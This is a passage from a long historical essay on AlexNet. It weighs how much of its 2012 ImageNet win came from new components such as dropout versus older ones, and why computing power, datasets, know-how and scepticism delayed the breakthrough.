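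The colour changes were more unusual. The team worked out the directions in which the colours of ImageNet's pixels vary most. For every training photograph, the program drew three random numbers and shifted all the pixels by the same small amount along those directions. This gave the network examples of how an object can look under different light. The colour changes lowered the top-1 error by over one percentage point. Clevert and colleagues used patches and flips in 2015 but no colour changes.

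The 11 by 11 filters of the first layer have also fallen out of use. A lecturer at Imperial College London tells students that other researchers have since shown that such large filters are unnecessary.

### Rectified linear units

Krizhevsky's team ranked rectified linear units, which use f(x) = max(0, x), as the most important feature of their design. The slides call the traditional tanh units "very bad (slow to train)".

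Tanh units train slowly because the backward pass multiplies the correction signal by the slope of the activation function at every layer. At x = 2 the slope of tanh is only about 0.07, so three such layers would reduce the signal to about 1/2,800 of its size, ignoring the weights. A rectified unit has a slope of exactly 1 for any positive input, however large. For negative inputs its slope is zero, so a unit whose input is always negative never learns. The team therefore gave many units a starting constant of 1 to push their inputs above zero.

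The team measured the sixfold gain in training speed on a four-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They chose the step size separately for each kind of unit to make training as fast as possible, then counted the passes through the data until the training error fell to 25%. The gain varies with network design, but if it had been the same for AlexNet, its training run of five to six days would have taken a month or more with the slower units.

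The effect on AlexNet's error can't be calculated from this, because with tanh units the team would have trained fewer and smaller networks. When Mishkin and colleagues replaced the rectified units with tanh in their copy, the top-1 error rose by seven points. But they stopped both versions after the same number of corrections, which put the tanh version, which learns more slowly, at a disadvantage. A network with an older S-shaped formula, the sigmoid, did not learn at all. Rectified units have lasted better than most of AlexNet's features. In Mishkin's trials, the best replacement that needed a similar amount of computation improved on them by 1.7 points, and with batch normalisation the differences within this family of formulas nearly vanished.

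### Dropout

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues) introduced dropout in July 2012, about three months before Krizhevsky presented AlexNet at a conference in Florence.

Dropout switches off each unit in the chosen layers with a probability of one half, making a new random selection for every training image. The program then runs the image forwards and the correction backwards through the remaining units. Without dropout, a unit can become useful only in combination with a few particular others, and that combination may fit the training images but fail on new ones. Dropout discourages this because any of the other units may be missing. It can also be seen as training a huge number of different networks that share their weights. After training, the program uses all the units but halves their outputs, which roughly averages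 the predictions of those networks. Hinton's team noted a similarity to a theory about the role of sex in evolution, in which the constant reshuffling of genes favours those that work well in many combinations.

Dropout also worked on several other tasks. It cut a simple network's errors on 10,000 handwritten digits from 160 to about 130, and to about 110 when the program also dropped a fifth of the pixels. On a standard speech test, it cut the error rate from 22.7% to 19.7%. AlexNet used dropout in its two layers of 4,096 units. This roughly doubled the number of weight corrections needed in training.

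Hinton's team also tested dropout on the photographs from the 2010 ImageNet contest, using a network much like AlexNet on a single graphics card. The top-1 error was 48.6% without dropout and 42.4% with it. The best published result by other methods was 45.7%, so the network beat them only with dropout. The network without dropout also lacked the two large fully connected layers, because they overfitted so badly without dropout that they made the result worse. The 6.2-point drop in error is therefore the joint effect of dropout and the layers it made usable.

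Only one later trial removed dropout alone, and it is weak evidence of how much dropout mattered. Mishkin and colleagues removed it from a version of their copy of the network that used random pooling, and the error rose by only 0.9 points, but random pooling may already have provided some of the same benefit. Clevert and colleagues still used dropout in 2015, but by then GoogLeNet and ResNet, which won the contest in 2014 and 2015, had done away with the large fully connected layers that dropout was meant to keep from overfitting.

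### The score of a single network

The famous 15.3% error rate came from averaging the probabilities that seven networks gave for each category. The team trained five similar networks separately on the contest photographs. The other two had an extra convolutional layer, and the team trained them to classify the whole of ImageNet before training them on the contest's 1,000 categories.

| Entry in the 2012 contest | Top-5 error | Lead over the runner-up |
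|---|---|---|
| One network | 18.2% | 8.0 points |
| Average of five networks | 16.4% | 9.8 points |
| Average of seven, two of them trained first on all of ImageNet | 15.3% | 10.9 points |
| Runner-up | 26.2% | |

The 18.2% comes from the validation photographs, which were set aside for checking progress, but the team reports that validation and test results never differed by more than 0.1 points. The runner-up from Tokyo also averaged several classifiers, so the fairest comparison is probably between the five networks and Tokyo's entry. A single network's answer was also an average, taken over its predictions for ten patches of each test photograph. On the 2010 photographs, averaging over patches lowered the top-5 error from 18.3% to 17.0%, more than any of the new features did. Averaging was an old and well-known technique, and the team cites its use in the Netflix Prize.

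### The code and a year of tuning

Combining the parts took a lot of programming, and Krizhevsky did most of it. On his web page, he lists several generations of GPU code from before AlexNet. One early program, for a network with a single convolutional layer, ran about 140 times faster on a GPU than a plain version on an ordinary processor. He suspected, though, that Intel could narrow the gap with better software.

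In June 2011 Krizhevsky started *cuda-convnet*, whose convolution code was several times faster than his earlier routines. It already supported rectified units and overlapping pooling. In March 2012 he added the kind of normalisation that AlexNet uses. That July, with help from a user, he fixed a bug in a related step that had been producing wrong gradients near the edges of images. Such mistakes are hard to notice because a network with slightly wrong gradients still learns, only less well. The program therefore had a built-in check that compared the gradients from backpropagation with gradients computed numerically. For convolution, it had separate GPU programs for the forward pass, for carrying the error back to the layer below, and for computing the filters' gradients.

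For ImageNet, Krizhevsky also had to keep both graphics cards busy. While they trained on one batch of photographs, the computer copied the next batch to their memory, cropped and recoloured the one after that, and read a fourth from the disk. The compressed photographs took up 27 gigabytes.

The Computer History Museum released the source code of the 2012 version of AlexNet in March 2025. Hsu had asked Krizhevsky about it in 2020, but Google owned the rights because it had bought the company that AlexNet's three creators founded, and the negotiations took five years. People at Google had to help the museum identify the right version among many. Many programs called AlexNet on GitHub are reconstructions from the paper. JikGuard's *AlexNet, the AI model that started it all, released in source code* puts the source folder at only 200 kilobytes. That is perhaps 5,000 lines, which one good programmer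 could type out in a few weeks.

Most of the effort went into finding settings that worked, so the length of the code is a poor measure of it. According to Hsu, Krizhevsky spent most of a year adjusting and retraining the network, and Hinton's summary for the museum was that "Alex made it work". A full run took five to six days, so one computer could complete about 65 in a year, and Krizhevsky could not have tried many combinations at full size. He also adjusted the step size by hand during training, dividing it by ten whenever the validation error stopped improving.

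The published top-1 error on the 2010 photographs fell by 4.9 points within months. It was 42.4% in the dropout paper of July 2012, 39.7% in what seems to be an earlier version of the abstract still shown on the conference page for *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, and 37.5% in the final paper. The second graphics card and the colour changes would explain nearly three of those points, and tuning probably accounts for much of the rest.

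### Was a new component responsible for the win?

The second graphics card lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 points, the normalisation by 1.2 and the overlapping pooling by 0.3. If the effects simply add, they total 2.7 points, about a quarter of the winning margin of 10.9 points and a third of a single network's lead.

Adding them is a reasonable approximation for a network like this one. Mishkin and colleagues applied five later improvements to their copy together, and the total gain of 5.9 points was only slightly less than the sum of the separate gains. (The same changes made GoogLeNet worse.)

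The four features appear to account for a larger share of AlexNet's lead in top-1 error, the only measure that includes the colour changes. Their individual reductions add up to at least 4.5 points, and AlexNet led the best earlier method on the 2010 photographs by 8.2 points. But 1.7 of the 4.5 points came from the second card, which allowed more filters. Without the normalisation, the overlapping windows and the colour changes, AlexNet would still have led by about five points.

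Mishkin's trials also give an idea of how much the old parts mattered at the scale AlexNet used them.

| Change to the copy of AlexNet | Top-1 error | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | |
| 200,000 training photographs instead of 1.2 million | 69.5% | +16.6 |
| 400,000 training photographs | 60.7% | +7.8 |
| Half as many filters | 58.4% | +5.5 |
| No added constants in the units | 55.5% | +2.6 |
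| Separate pooling blocks instead of overlapping windows | 51.6% | −1.3 |

Long before 2012, neural networks routinely had each unit add a constant to its input. Removing that constant lowered accuracy more than removing any of the new features did in tests by Krizhevsky's team. Training on a sixth of the photographs lowered top-1 accuracy by twice AlexNet's entire lead over the older methods. Those methods would also have done worse with fewer photographs, so the drop doesn't measure how much of the lead came from ImageNet. These results suggest that the lead can't be divided into shares, because several of the parts were each indispensable.

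Dropout is the main difficulty for the claim that the breakthrough came from combining older components. If the changes that gained 4.9 points after July 2012 had helped a network without dropout or the large layers by the same amount, its top-1 error would have been about 43.7%, only two points better than the best older method. Removing the normalisation, overlapping pooling and colour changes as well would eliminate that lead. This estimate is rough because it adds up effects from different networks, and a team without dropout would have looked for other ways to limit overfitting.

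By the test used here, dropout is an old component. Its inventors had already published it and shown that it worked on digits and speech, and AlexNet used it unchanged. On that reading, the narrower claim that no new component was responsible for the gain holds. But dropout had been published only three months earlier, and AlexNet's own makers had helped invent it. If dropout counts as part of the AlexNet project, the claim is false, because without this new component AlexNet would have won narrowly or not at all, rather than decisively.

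## Why did the parts not work together earlier?

LeCun's group trained a convolutional network with backpropagation in 1989, and AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012. There are four common explanations for the 23-year gap: computers were too slow, labelled datasets were too small, nobody knew how to train a deep network well, or too few researchers believed in neural networks to try. Each has some truth in it. We can estimate how much each one mattered because the computation needed for training can be calculated, and because later experiments changed one of these factors while holding others fixed.

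### How much computing AlexNet needed

LeCun's group published two zip-code readers in 1989. This calculation uses a network closely related to the one described earlier. It has about 9,760 weights and was trained on 7,291 digits. Processing one digit takes about 64,000 multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition).

The method in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* converts this into a total for the whole of training. It counts a multiply-add as two operations, as does Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. The forward and backward passes together take three times as many operations as the forward pass alone, because the backward pass multiplies twice at every connection, once to carry the slope down to the layer below and once to find the slope for the weight. Training therefore takes six operations for every multiply-add in the forward pass, each time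 the program processes an image.

LeCun's network: 64,000 × 6 × 167,693 ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁰

AlexNet: 0.72 billion × 6 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷

| | LeCun's network, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply-adds per image | 64,000 | 720 million |
| Images processed, counting repeats | 167,693 | 108 million |
| Total operations | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Training time | 3 days | 5 to 6 days |
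| Operations per second | 250,000 | about 1 trillion |

LeCun's workstation, at 250,000 operations a second, would have needed about 60,000 years to train AlexNet. Krizhevsky's two graphics cards were about four million times as fast, which amounts to 22 doublings of speed in 23 years.

The figure of 64,000 comes from a modern reconstruction of LeCun's network, in which part of the wiring is a guess, and the 720 million comes from AlexNet's layer sizes. OpenAI aims to be right within a factor of two or three, so the answer could be anywhere from 20,000 to 180,000 years. A bigger problem is that the 1989 run was probably slow even for its machine. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, puts the typical research workstation of the 1990s at ten million operations a second. At that speed, AlexNet would still have taken about 1,500 years. The calculation also leaves out memory, and AlexNet's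 weights alone take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each.

If computing speed had doubled at a steady rate between 1989 and 2012, one training run of AlexNet would have taken about 1,100 years in 1995, 42 years in 2000, a year and a half in 2005 and six weeks in 2009. Real progress was less even, with a jump when GPUs became easy to program, but the run would still have been impractical in the 1990s under any plausible correction.

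Specialized hardware was also too slow. LeCun's colleagues at Bell Labs built a chip called ANNA that ran convolutional networks about 500 times faster than the best workstations of its day. It ran a network with 130,000 connections in about a millisecond, but at that rate the multiply-adds in AlexNet's training would have taken nearly 60 years. ANNA also stored each weight in only six bits, or 64 levels, which is probably too coarse for the tiny corrections that training makes. Thinking Machines built parallel computers in the 1980s with neural networks in mind, but one of its founders says in an interview for Web of Stories that its machine turned out to be thousands of times too slow for them.

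### What a graphics card did for handwritten digits

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues came close to testing the effect of computing power alone in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). They used MNIST, a standard dataset from 1998 with 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Their networks were fully connected, with no shared filters, and used the old tanh units. They trained the networks by plain backpropagation on an Nvidia GTX 280, which ran the algorithm 40 times faster than an ordinary processor.

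Their best network had five middle layers and 12 million weights. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%, and its second guess was right for 30 of those. More complicated methods had set the previous records of 0.39% and 0.40%. Training took nearly five days with a graphics card and would have taken more than six months without one.

The group had one other advantage, a technique for distorting images that other researchers had published in 2003. Before every pass through the data, the program rotated, stretched and warped each digit, partly to imitate the unsteady muscles of a writer's hand, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. This effectively gave the group more data, and producing it took only computing time.

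Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms, which seems right for digit recognition. They could find no earlier work on training really big plain networks on MNIST, and they thought this was partly because such networks had not seemed to do better than shallow ones.

### Why photographs needed more data

Most earlier labelled collections held only tens of thousands of images. Distorting a handwritten 4 gives thousands of plausible 4s, but distorting a photograph of one leopard can't produce a different leopard in a different tree. AlexNet's developers had 1.2 million photographs, which they cropped, flipped and recoloured, and they still had trouble with overfitting. When Mishkin's team trained a copy of AlexNet on fewer photographs, it did far worse.

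LeCun recalls that before the internet, large datasets existed for only a few tasks, such as handwriting and speech recognition. Neural networks succeeded first on these same tasks. By the late 1990s, a system from LeCun's group was reading between 10% and 20% of bank cheques in the United States. By 2009, groups at Microsoft, Google and IBM were using deep networks to cut speech recognition error rates significantly. This is good evidence that a lack of data held back the recognition of photographs. But speech researchers had large datasets for years before 2009, so a lack of data can't have been the only obstacle.

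### Vanishing gradients

The third explanation is missing know-how, and its best-known example is the vanishing gradient. Sepp Hochreiter, then a student in Munich, analysed the problem in a 1991 thesis. Take a network with a single unit in each layer. At every layer, the backward pass multiplies the correction signal by the weight w and by the slope of the unit's formula, f′(x). After n layers,

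slope at the bottom = slope at the top × w₁f′(x₁) × w₂f′(x₂) × … × wₙf′(xₙ)

The slope of the sigmoid function is never more than a quarter. If no weight is larger than 1, each layer cuts the error signal to a quarter or less. Five layers leave at most 1/1,024 of it, and ten layers less than a millionth. The lowest layers then hardly learn, although everything above depends on them. Large weights cause the opposite problem. If each layer doubles the signal, ten layers multiply it by 1,024, and the corrections become far too big. The signal keeps a usable size only if each layer multiplies it by a factor close to 1.

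Better starting weights and the rectified unit both help keep the training signal from vanishing, although it can still explode, according to course slides from the University of Maryland. Neither remedy needed a faster computer. Fukushima had used the rectified formula by 1980, and in 1989 LeCun's team scaled each unit's starting weights to its number of inputs.

Vanishing gradients were also evidently less of a barrier than many people thought, at least on digits. Cireşan and colleagues trained a network with nine middle layers of tanh units and small random starting weights. It reached an error rate of 0.44%, a little worse than the network with five middle layers.

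### Pre-training and Hinton's change of mind

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published another remedy, which became known as pre-training. The first layer learns to model the images themselves, without labels. Its outputs then serve as the data for a second layer, and so on. Finally the program adds output units and adjusts all the weights with backpropagation. In *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, Hinton presented this as a solution to both the shortage of labelled data and the difficulty of finding good weights. In a talk at Google that VoiceTube has transcribed, he explained that a label contains little information, while the program can learn features from large amounts of unlabelled data.

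LeCun credits results of this kind with bringing enough researchers back to neural networks by 2007, when the field took the name "deep learning". But AlexNet did not use unsupervised pre-training. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* says that it was left out to keep the experiments simple and that it was expected to help. Two of the seven networks behind the winning score did train first on a larger set of photographs, but with labels. Unsupervised pre-training therefore contributed to the breakthrough by persuading people to work on deep networks, not as a component of AlexNet.

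Hinton told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that he had long blamed the algorithms and the reliance on labels for the earlier failures, but had come to think "it was mainly a question of scale". In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from his 2012 online course, he said that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small, and that the starting weights had typically been too small, which made the gradients vanish.

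A later version of the diagnosis, which course slides from the University of Waterloo attribute to Hinton, gives larger numbers, with datasets thousands of times too small and computers millions of times too slow. It also lists bad starting weights and the wrong nonlinear formula as causes. The prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* mentions only data and computation.

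These figures agree fairly well with the calculation above. Computers became about four million times faster between 1989 and 2012. The 2012 lecture was about the late 1990s, and the same trend makes computers about 10,000 times faster in 2012 than in 1998. AlexNet's training set had 165 times as many images as LeCun's set of digits, and the whole of ImageNet had about 2,000 times as many. Hinton has a stake in this explanation, because if scale was the problem, the algorithm he championed was not at fault. But others have tested what better know-how could have achieved without more data and faster computers.

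### Karpathy's rerun of the 1989 network

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network to see how much 33 years of research could improve it. Training took three days on a Sun workstation in 1989 and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original digits seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank MNIST digits to 16 by 16 pixels and used as many for training and testing as LeCun's team had. LeCun's team had reported 102 errors on 2,007 test digits. Karpathy's version made 82 errors before he began changing it step by step.

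| Version of the network | Test errors out of 2,007 |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt as in 1989 | 82 |
| Modern measure of error for choosing among categories | 87 |
| + AdamW, a newer rule for correcting the weights | 72 |
| + random shifts of each digit by up to one pixel, 60 passes instead of 23 | 43 |
| + dropout and rectified units, 80 passes | 32 |
| Rebuilt as in 1989, but with 50,000 training digits and 100 passes | 54 |
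| 50,000 training digits and the modern methods | 24 |

With so few errors, differences of five or ten may be due to chance, but the larger ones are clear. Later techniques cut the errors by about 60%, and seven times the data cut them by about a third. The two gains overlap, since together they removed 58 errors rather than the 78 that the separate reductions add up to. Most of the improvement from the later techniques came from shifting the digits and from dropout, which both help prevent overfitting and so substitute for more data. Rectified units alone made no substantial difference in so small a network.

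After these gains, Karpathy tried normalising the weights and building a miniature transformer (the design behind today's language models), but neither helped. Several other inventions, such as batch normalisation, mainly stabilise the training of networks much larger than this one. He concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

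Even the improvements that worked would have taken a lot of computing time in 1989. Eighty passes would have taken ten days or more on the Sun workstation. Training on 50,000 digits for 100 passes would have required about 30 times as many corrections as the original run, or roughly three months. Researchers learn what works by trying many things, so slow computers also delayed that learning.

### How many years could know-how have saved?

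In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much later know-how reduced the computing needed to classify photographs. They compared 16 network designs published between 2012 and 2019, all trained on ImageNet. For each design, they counted the operations needed to reach 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the level of their own copy of AlexNet.

The most efficient was EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, which needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet to reach the same score. It took four passes through the photographs instead of 90, and each pass took about half as many operations. The computing needed for AlexNet's score therefore halved every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown attribute the gain to methods including batch normalisation, connections that skip layers, and wiring that leaves out many of the connections. In their experiments, even a small change,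 lowering the step size smoothly during training instead of in sudden drops, made many designs two to four times as efficient by this measure.

A factor of 44 is about five and a half doublings. If computers doubled in speed roughly once a year, know-how from 2019 was equivalent to between five and six years of hardware progress. Someone with that know-how could have matched AlexNet in the same five or six days on hardware from about 2007. In 1989 it would have helped very little, because it would have cut the training time from 60,000 years to about 1,400.

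The estimate could be too high or too low. Hernandez and Brown point out that their copy of AlexNet reached almost its final accuracy after 62 passes. If its makers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30, which is worth about five years of hardware. But designers tuned the later networks for final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's level quickly, so the true factor may be higher. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an estimate that the computing required for image classification halved every nine months. Over seven years, that would be worth about ten years of hardware. However, EfficientNet came out of an automated search through possible designs, and the count leaves out the computing used in that search.

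Better know-how alone could not have brought the result forward by the full amount in these figures, because ImageNet didn't exist in 2007. Even with perfect know-how, the breakthrough could have come only three years sooner, in 2009, unless the dataset had also appeared earlier.

### Did disbelief cause the delay?

By the late 1990s most researchers in machine learning had given up on backpropagation. Many turned to support vector machines, which took less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory, as Hinton admits in *The ups and downs of back propagation*. In 1995 Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, and Larry Jackel, who ran LeCun's department at Bell Labs, made a bet about backpropagation in which both turned out to be wrong. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why big networks trained with backpropagation worked well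 on large datasets. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

Disbelief in neural networks lasted until AlexNet's win. Around 2012 the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and others on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. LeCun says that convolutional networks were already setting records at detecting pedestrians and marking out objects in pictures, but that vision researchers largely ignored them. Researchers joked that putting "neural networks" in a title lowered a paper's chances at one of the main machine learning conferences. Some of the scepticism was reasonable. Vision researchers regarded MNIST as a toy problem, and one of them told Hinton that he would have to win on the datasets they used.

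Before about 2005, this disbelief cannot have delayed work on photographs much, because training AlexNet on a single workstation in 1995 would have taken over a thousand years. Researchers might have divided the work among many machines, but Cireşan and colleagues note that communication delays between computers make this hard. The indirect harm may have been greater. LeCun and Léon Bottou began writing a program for building neural networks in 1987, but AT&T did not release it as open source until 2002, when few people were interested. LeCun thinks the field declined partly because it lacked such shared software, and revived partly because free software became available.

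Disbelief better explains the delay after 2007. A researcher with a graphics card and CUDA could have run something like the 2010 MNIST experiment up to three years earlier, because the dataset and the algorithm already existed.

### The last part to arrive

ImageNet was the last of AlexNet's four main parts to become available. Li's group published it in 2009, two years after the release of CUDA and 20 years after LeCun's network. ImageNet was therefore the limiting component, and AlexNet followed three years later. Counting dropout as a separate component would shorten the lag to three months, but dropout came from the same Toronto group as AlexNet, so it did not delay the combination in the same way.

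Slow hardware accounts for some of the three years. On the smooth trend, one computer could have completed about nine full training runs in a year in 2009, compared with about 65 in 2012, and Krizhevsky needed most of a year of tuning even at the faster rate. Lack of interest probably accounts for some too. Cireşan's group had fast GPU software by 2010 and was winning contests with it from 2011, but on smaller datasets than ImageNet. Sutskever talked Krizhevsky into trying ImageNet in 2011, so at most two of the three years passed before the eventual 2012 winners started.

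## Would the breakthrough have come without AlexNet?

By the time Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet in 2011, at least four other groups had already run neural networks on graphics cards. One of them, in Lugano, Switzerland, was winning contests with a convolutional network much like AlexNet. Without Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, the breakthrough would perhaps have come only a little later.

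### Neural networks on graphics cards before AlexNet

Cireşan and colleagues recall that until 2007, programmers had to write any non-graphics calculation as a series of drawing operations to run it on a GPU. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard ran convolutional networks this way in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006). They also found a way to speed up the networks on any computer by rearranging each layer's calculation into a single multiplication of two large grids of numbers, for which fast software already existed. On an ordinary processor, this made character recognition 2.4 to 3 times faster. The GPU version was 3.1 to 4.1 times faster, so the GPU itself added little.

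Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, reported much larger gains from a card with CUDA. They wanted to train networks with 100 million weights, while the published networks they used for comparison had 1.6 to 3.8 million. Training at this scale took several weeks on an ordinary processor and about a day on their Nvidia GTX 280. In their trials the card was 12 to 72 times faster, with the largest gains on large networks, which could keep more of its 240 cores busy at once. By 2009 a team could therefore train a network with more weights than AlexNet. But these networks learned from unlabelled images and did not share filters across the image, and the trials measured training speed rather than how well the networks recognised images.

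In *Accelerating large-scale convolutional neural networks with parallel graphics multiprocessors*, Scherer, Schulz and Behnke of the University of Bonn used CUDA to train convolutional networks about a hundred times faster. They wanted to apply such networks to large sets of high-resolution photographs, as AlexNet later did.

### DanNet

*High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, January 2011) described the network now called DanNet. The group's GPU program allowed a wider range of convolutional network designs than earlier ones had. Two of their four graphics cards were GTX 580s, the model Krizhevsky used for AlexNet. DanNet had several convolutional layers and max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each block, and the group trained it by plain backpropagation. It still used tanh units and did not use dropout, which had not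 yet been invented.

The group then trained several such networks, often on differently prepared versions of the same images, and averaged their outputs. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported large improvements on several datasets.

| Task | Training images | Categories | Pixels per side | Error | Best rival error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
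| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 10 | 29 | 0.23% | 0.39% |
| Traffic signs | 26,640 | 43 | 48 | 0.54% | about 1.6% |
| Handwritten Chinese characters | 938,679 | 3,755 | 48 | 6.5% | 10.01% |
| Tiny photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 10 | 32 | 11.21% | 18.50% |

On traffic signs, the 25 networks together made 68 mistakes on 12,569 test images, and people made about twice as many. Training took 37 hours on four graphics cards. The closest competitor was also a neural network. Schmidhuber (2013) says in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* that his laboratory's error rate was a third of that network's and a sixth of the best non-neural method's. So a second team's network had also beaten every non-neural method on this task.

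Hsu dates four of DanNet's contest wins to 2011, but Schmidhuber dates two of them to 2012. The two wins that both place in 2011 were for recognizing Chinese handwriting and traffic signs. The other two were for tracing nerve cells in microscope images and finding dividing cells in images of breast cancer tissue. The last of the four came ten days before the ImageNet result.

Hsu attributes DanNet's small influence to the size of its datasets. That is right for the traffic signs but not for the Chinese characters, a dataset with three quarters as many training images as AlexNet's and almost four times as many categories. The individual images were much smaller, however, with 2,304 grey values per character compared with 150,528 numbers per AlexNet input.

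To win the ImageNet contest, the Swiss group behind DanNet would have had to rewrite its software, judging by a rough estimate based on the network's speed on Chinese characters. One pass through the characters took 3.4 hours. Based on the layer sizes, the network needed about 75 million multiply-adds per character, so the program ran at roughly 34 billion operations a second, assuming it used one card. Each of Krizhevsky's cards managed about 500 billion. The Swiss program corrected the weights after every image, while Krizhevsky's processed 128 images at a time, which keeps a card busier. At the Swiss rate, training AlexNet on one card would have taken more than five months, though this is probably an overestimate because ImageNet's larger images would also have kept the card busier.

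Overfitting would have been a bigger problem. DanNet reached an error of 11.21% on CIFAR-10 only by averaging eight networks, which individually had a mean error of 17.42%. A single small network from Toronto had an error of 11%. Without dropout, even Toronto's network had done worse on ImageNet than the best older method. Averaging several networks might have closed that gap, but it would hardly have produced a decisive win.

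### Speech recognition without ImageNet

Speech recognition shows what the other components could do without ImageNet. Speech researchers already had large labelled datasets, and Hinton's group was training speech networks on GPUs by 2009. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) brought together results from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM.

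The standard recogniser had two main parts. A hidden Markov model tracked how sounds follow one another in time, and a Gaussian mixture model scored how well a short slice of the recording matched each possible sound. The four groups kept the hidden Markov model and replaced the Gaussian mixture model with a deep network, which typically took several neighbouring slices as input and gave a probability for each sound. They also used the old recogniser to label the training data by matching each moment of a recording to part of the transcript. A more accurate old recogniser produced better labels, which led to a better network.

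The earliest success, from 2009, was on TIMIT, a small dataset for recognising the separate sounds of speech. By 2012 the best deep network there had an error rate of 20.5%, compared with 21.7% for the best older method. The gains were larger on realistic tasks:

- On spoken queries to Microsoft's Bing search engine, with 24 hours of training speech, the share of sentences recognised correctly rose from 63.8% to 69.6%.
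- On Switchboard, a public benchmark, with 309 hours of training speech, the share of words recognised wrongly fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. This matched a combination of older systems trained on nearly seven times as much speech.

Most of these networks first learned from unlabelled speech, a method called pre-training that Hinton had promoted since 2006. Pre-training mattered little when there was enough labelled data. On Switchboard, it reduced the error by less than one percentage point. On the Bing queries, adding more unlabelled speech raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, while adding the same amount of labelled speech raised it by 2.1 points.

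Speech recognition is the best evidence that deep learning did not depend on AlexNet. The Switchboard network had seven layers of 2,048 units and no shared filters. Backpropagation and the recordings it used already existed, and the first gains came two years after CUDA. For speech, the limiting component was probably computing power. Microsoft, Google and IBM would have had good reason to keep investing in deep networks even if nobody had entered one in the ImageNet contest.

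### Why ImageNet persuaded people

Matthew Zeiler, one of the winners of the 2013 contest, has said that the speech results were promising but did not take off publicly as the ImageNet win did. Dotan and Milli quote this remark in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2020) and ask why one contest changed the field when earlier ones had not. A contest cannot prove that one method is better in general, so its influence depends on people believing that success on its task predicts success on others. Many believed this of ImageNet. Sutskever, for example, thought that a program that did really well on it could solve image recognition.

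Dotan and Milli give the size of the dataset as one important reason. The main earlier contest, PASCAL VOC, had 19,737 images in 20 categories in 2010. That year's ImageNet contest had 1,461,406 images in 1,000 categories, but it was only a "taster" event alongside the better-established PASCAL. Nobody entered a deep network in ImageNet in 2010 or 2011, but by 2014 nearly every entry was one.

One could argue that the shared contest was itself a component of the breakthrough. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) divides such a benchmark into four parts: a defined task, a dataset split for training and testing, a measure of error, and a public ranking. The American defence research agency DARPA made benchmarks of this kind the norm in the late 1980s. After years of disappointing results from the AI projects it had paid for, it wanted a way to tell whether anyone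 was making progress. Bill Highleyman had already set out many of the principles in a 1959 thesis on reading handwritten characters, and he sent the data to other researchers by post.

The contest format therefore meets the test for an old component, since it had worked for decades and Li's group used it without essential change. The public ranking did not make AlexNet any more accurate, and Krizhevsky could have trained the same network on ImageNet without the contest. But the ranking convinced other people better than AlexNet's makers could have on their own, because outsiders had set the task and judged the entries, using photographs that vision researchers took seriously.

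In an interview for Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023), *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning might have taken many more years to gain acceptance without benchmarks such as ImageNet. Hardt and Recht, in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), also treat benchmarks as central to the rise of deep learning. The history of speech recognition supports a weaker version of this view. Speech researchers changed their methods because of results on benchmarks they trusted, such as Switchboard. A trusted shared benchmark therefore seems to have been necessary, but it did not have to be ImageNet.

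Koch and Peterson (2024) are more critical. According to the summary in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), they think benchmarks based on accuracy favour deep learning, because more data and computing reliably improve its scores. They partly blame such benchmarks for the rapid disappearance of rival methods, including support vector machines, after about 2014. Dotan and Milli similarly argue that judging every method on huge datasets with unlimited computing favours neural networks, because other methods can do better with little data and some handle causal or logical reasoning better.

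This is a reasonable objection to how the field chose its methods, but it does not suggest that the adoption of deep learning was an accident. If the usual tests already favoured methods that improve with scale, and computing was getting cheaper every year, such a method was likely to win eventually.

Another, simpler explanation is that researchers had seen several successes in a row. By October 2012 they knew that deep learning had worked on speech, handwriting and traffic signs, and ImageNet may have been the result that persuaded them. Hsu writes that success with images, after speech, suggested that deep learning might be a general-purpose method. Even so, veteran vision researchers were not convinced when Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in Florence.

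### Schmidhuber's case for priority

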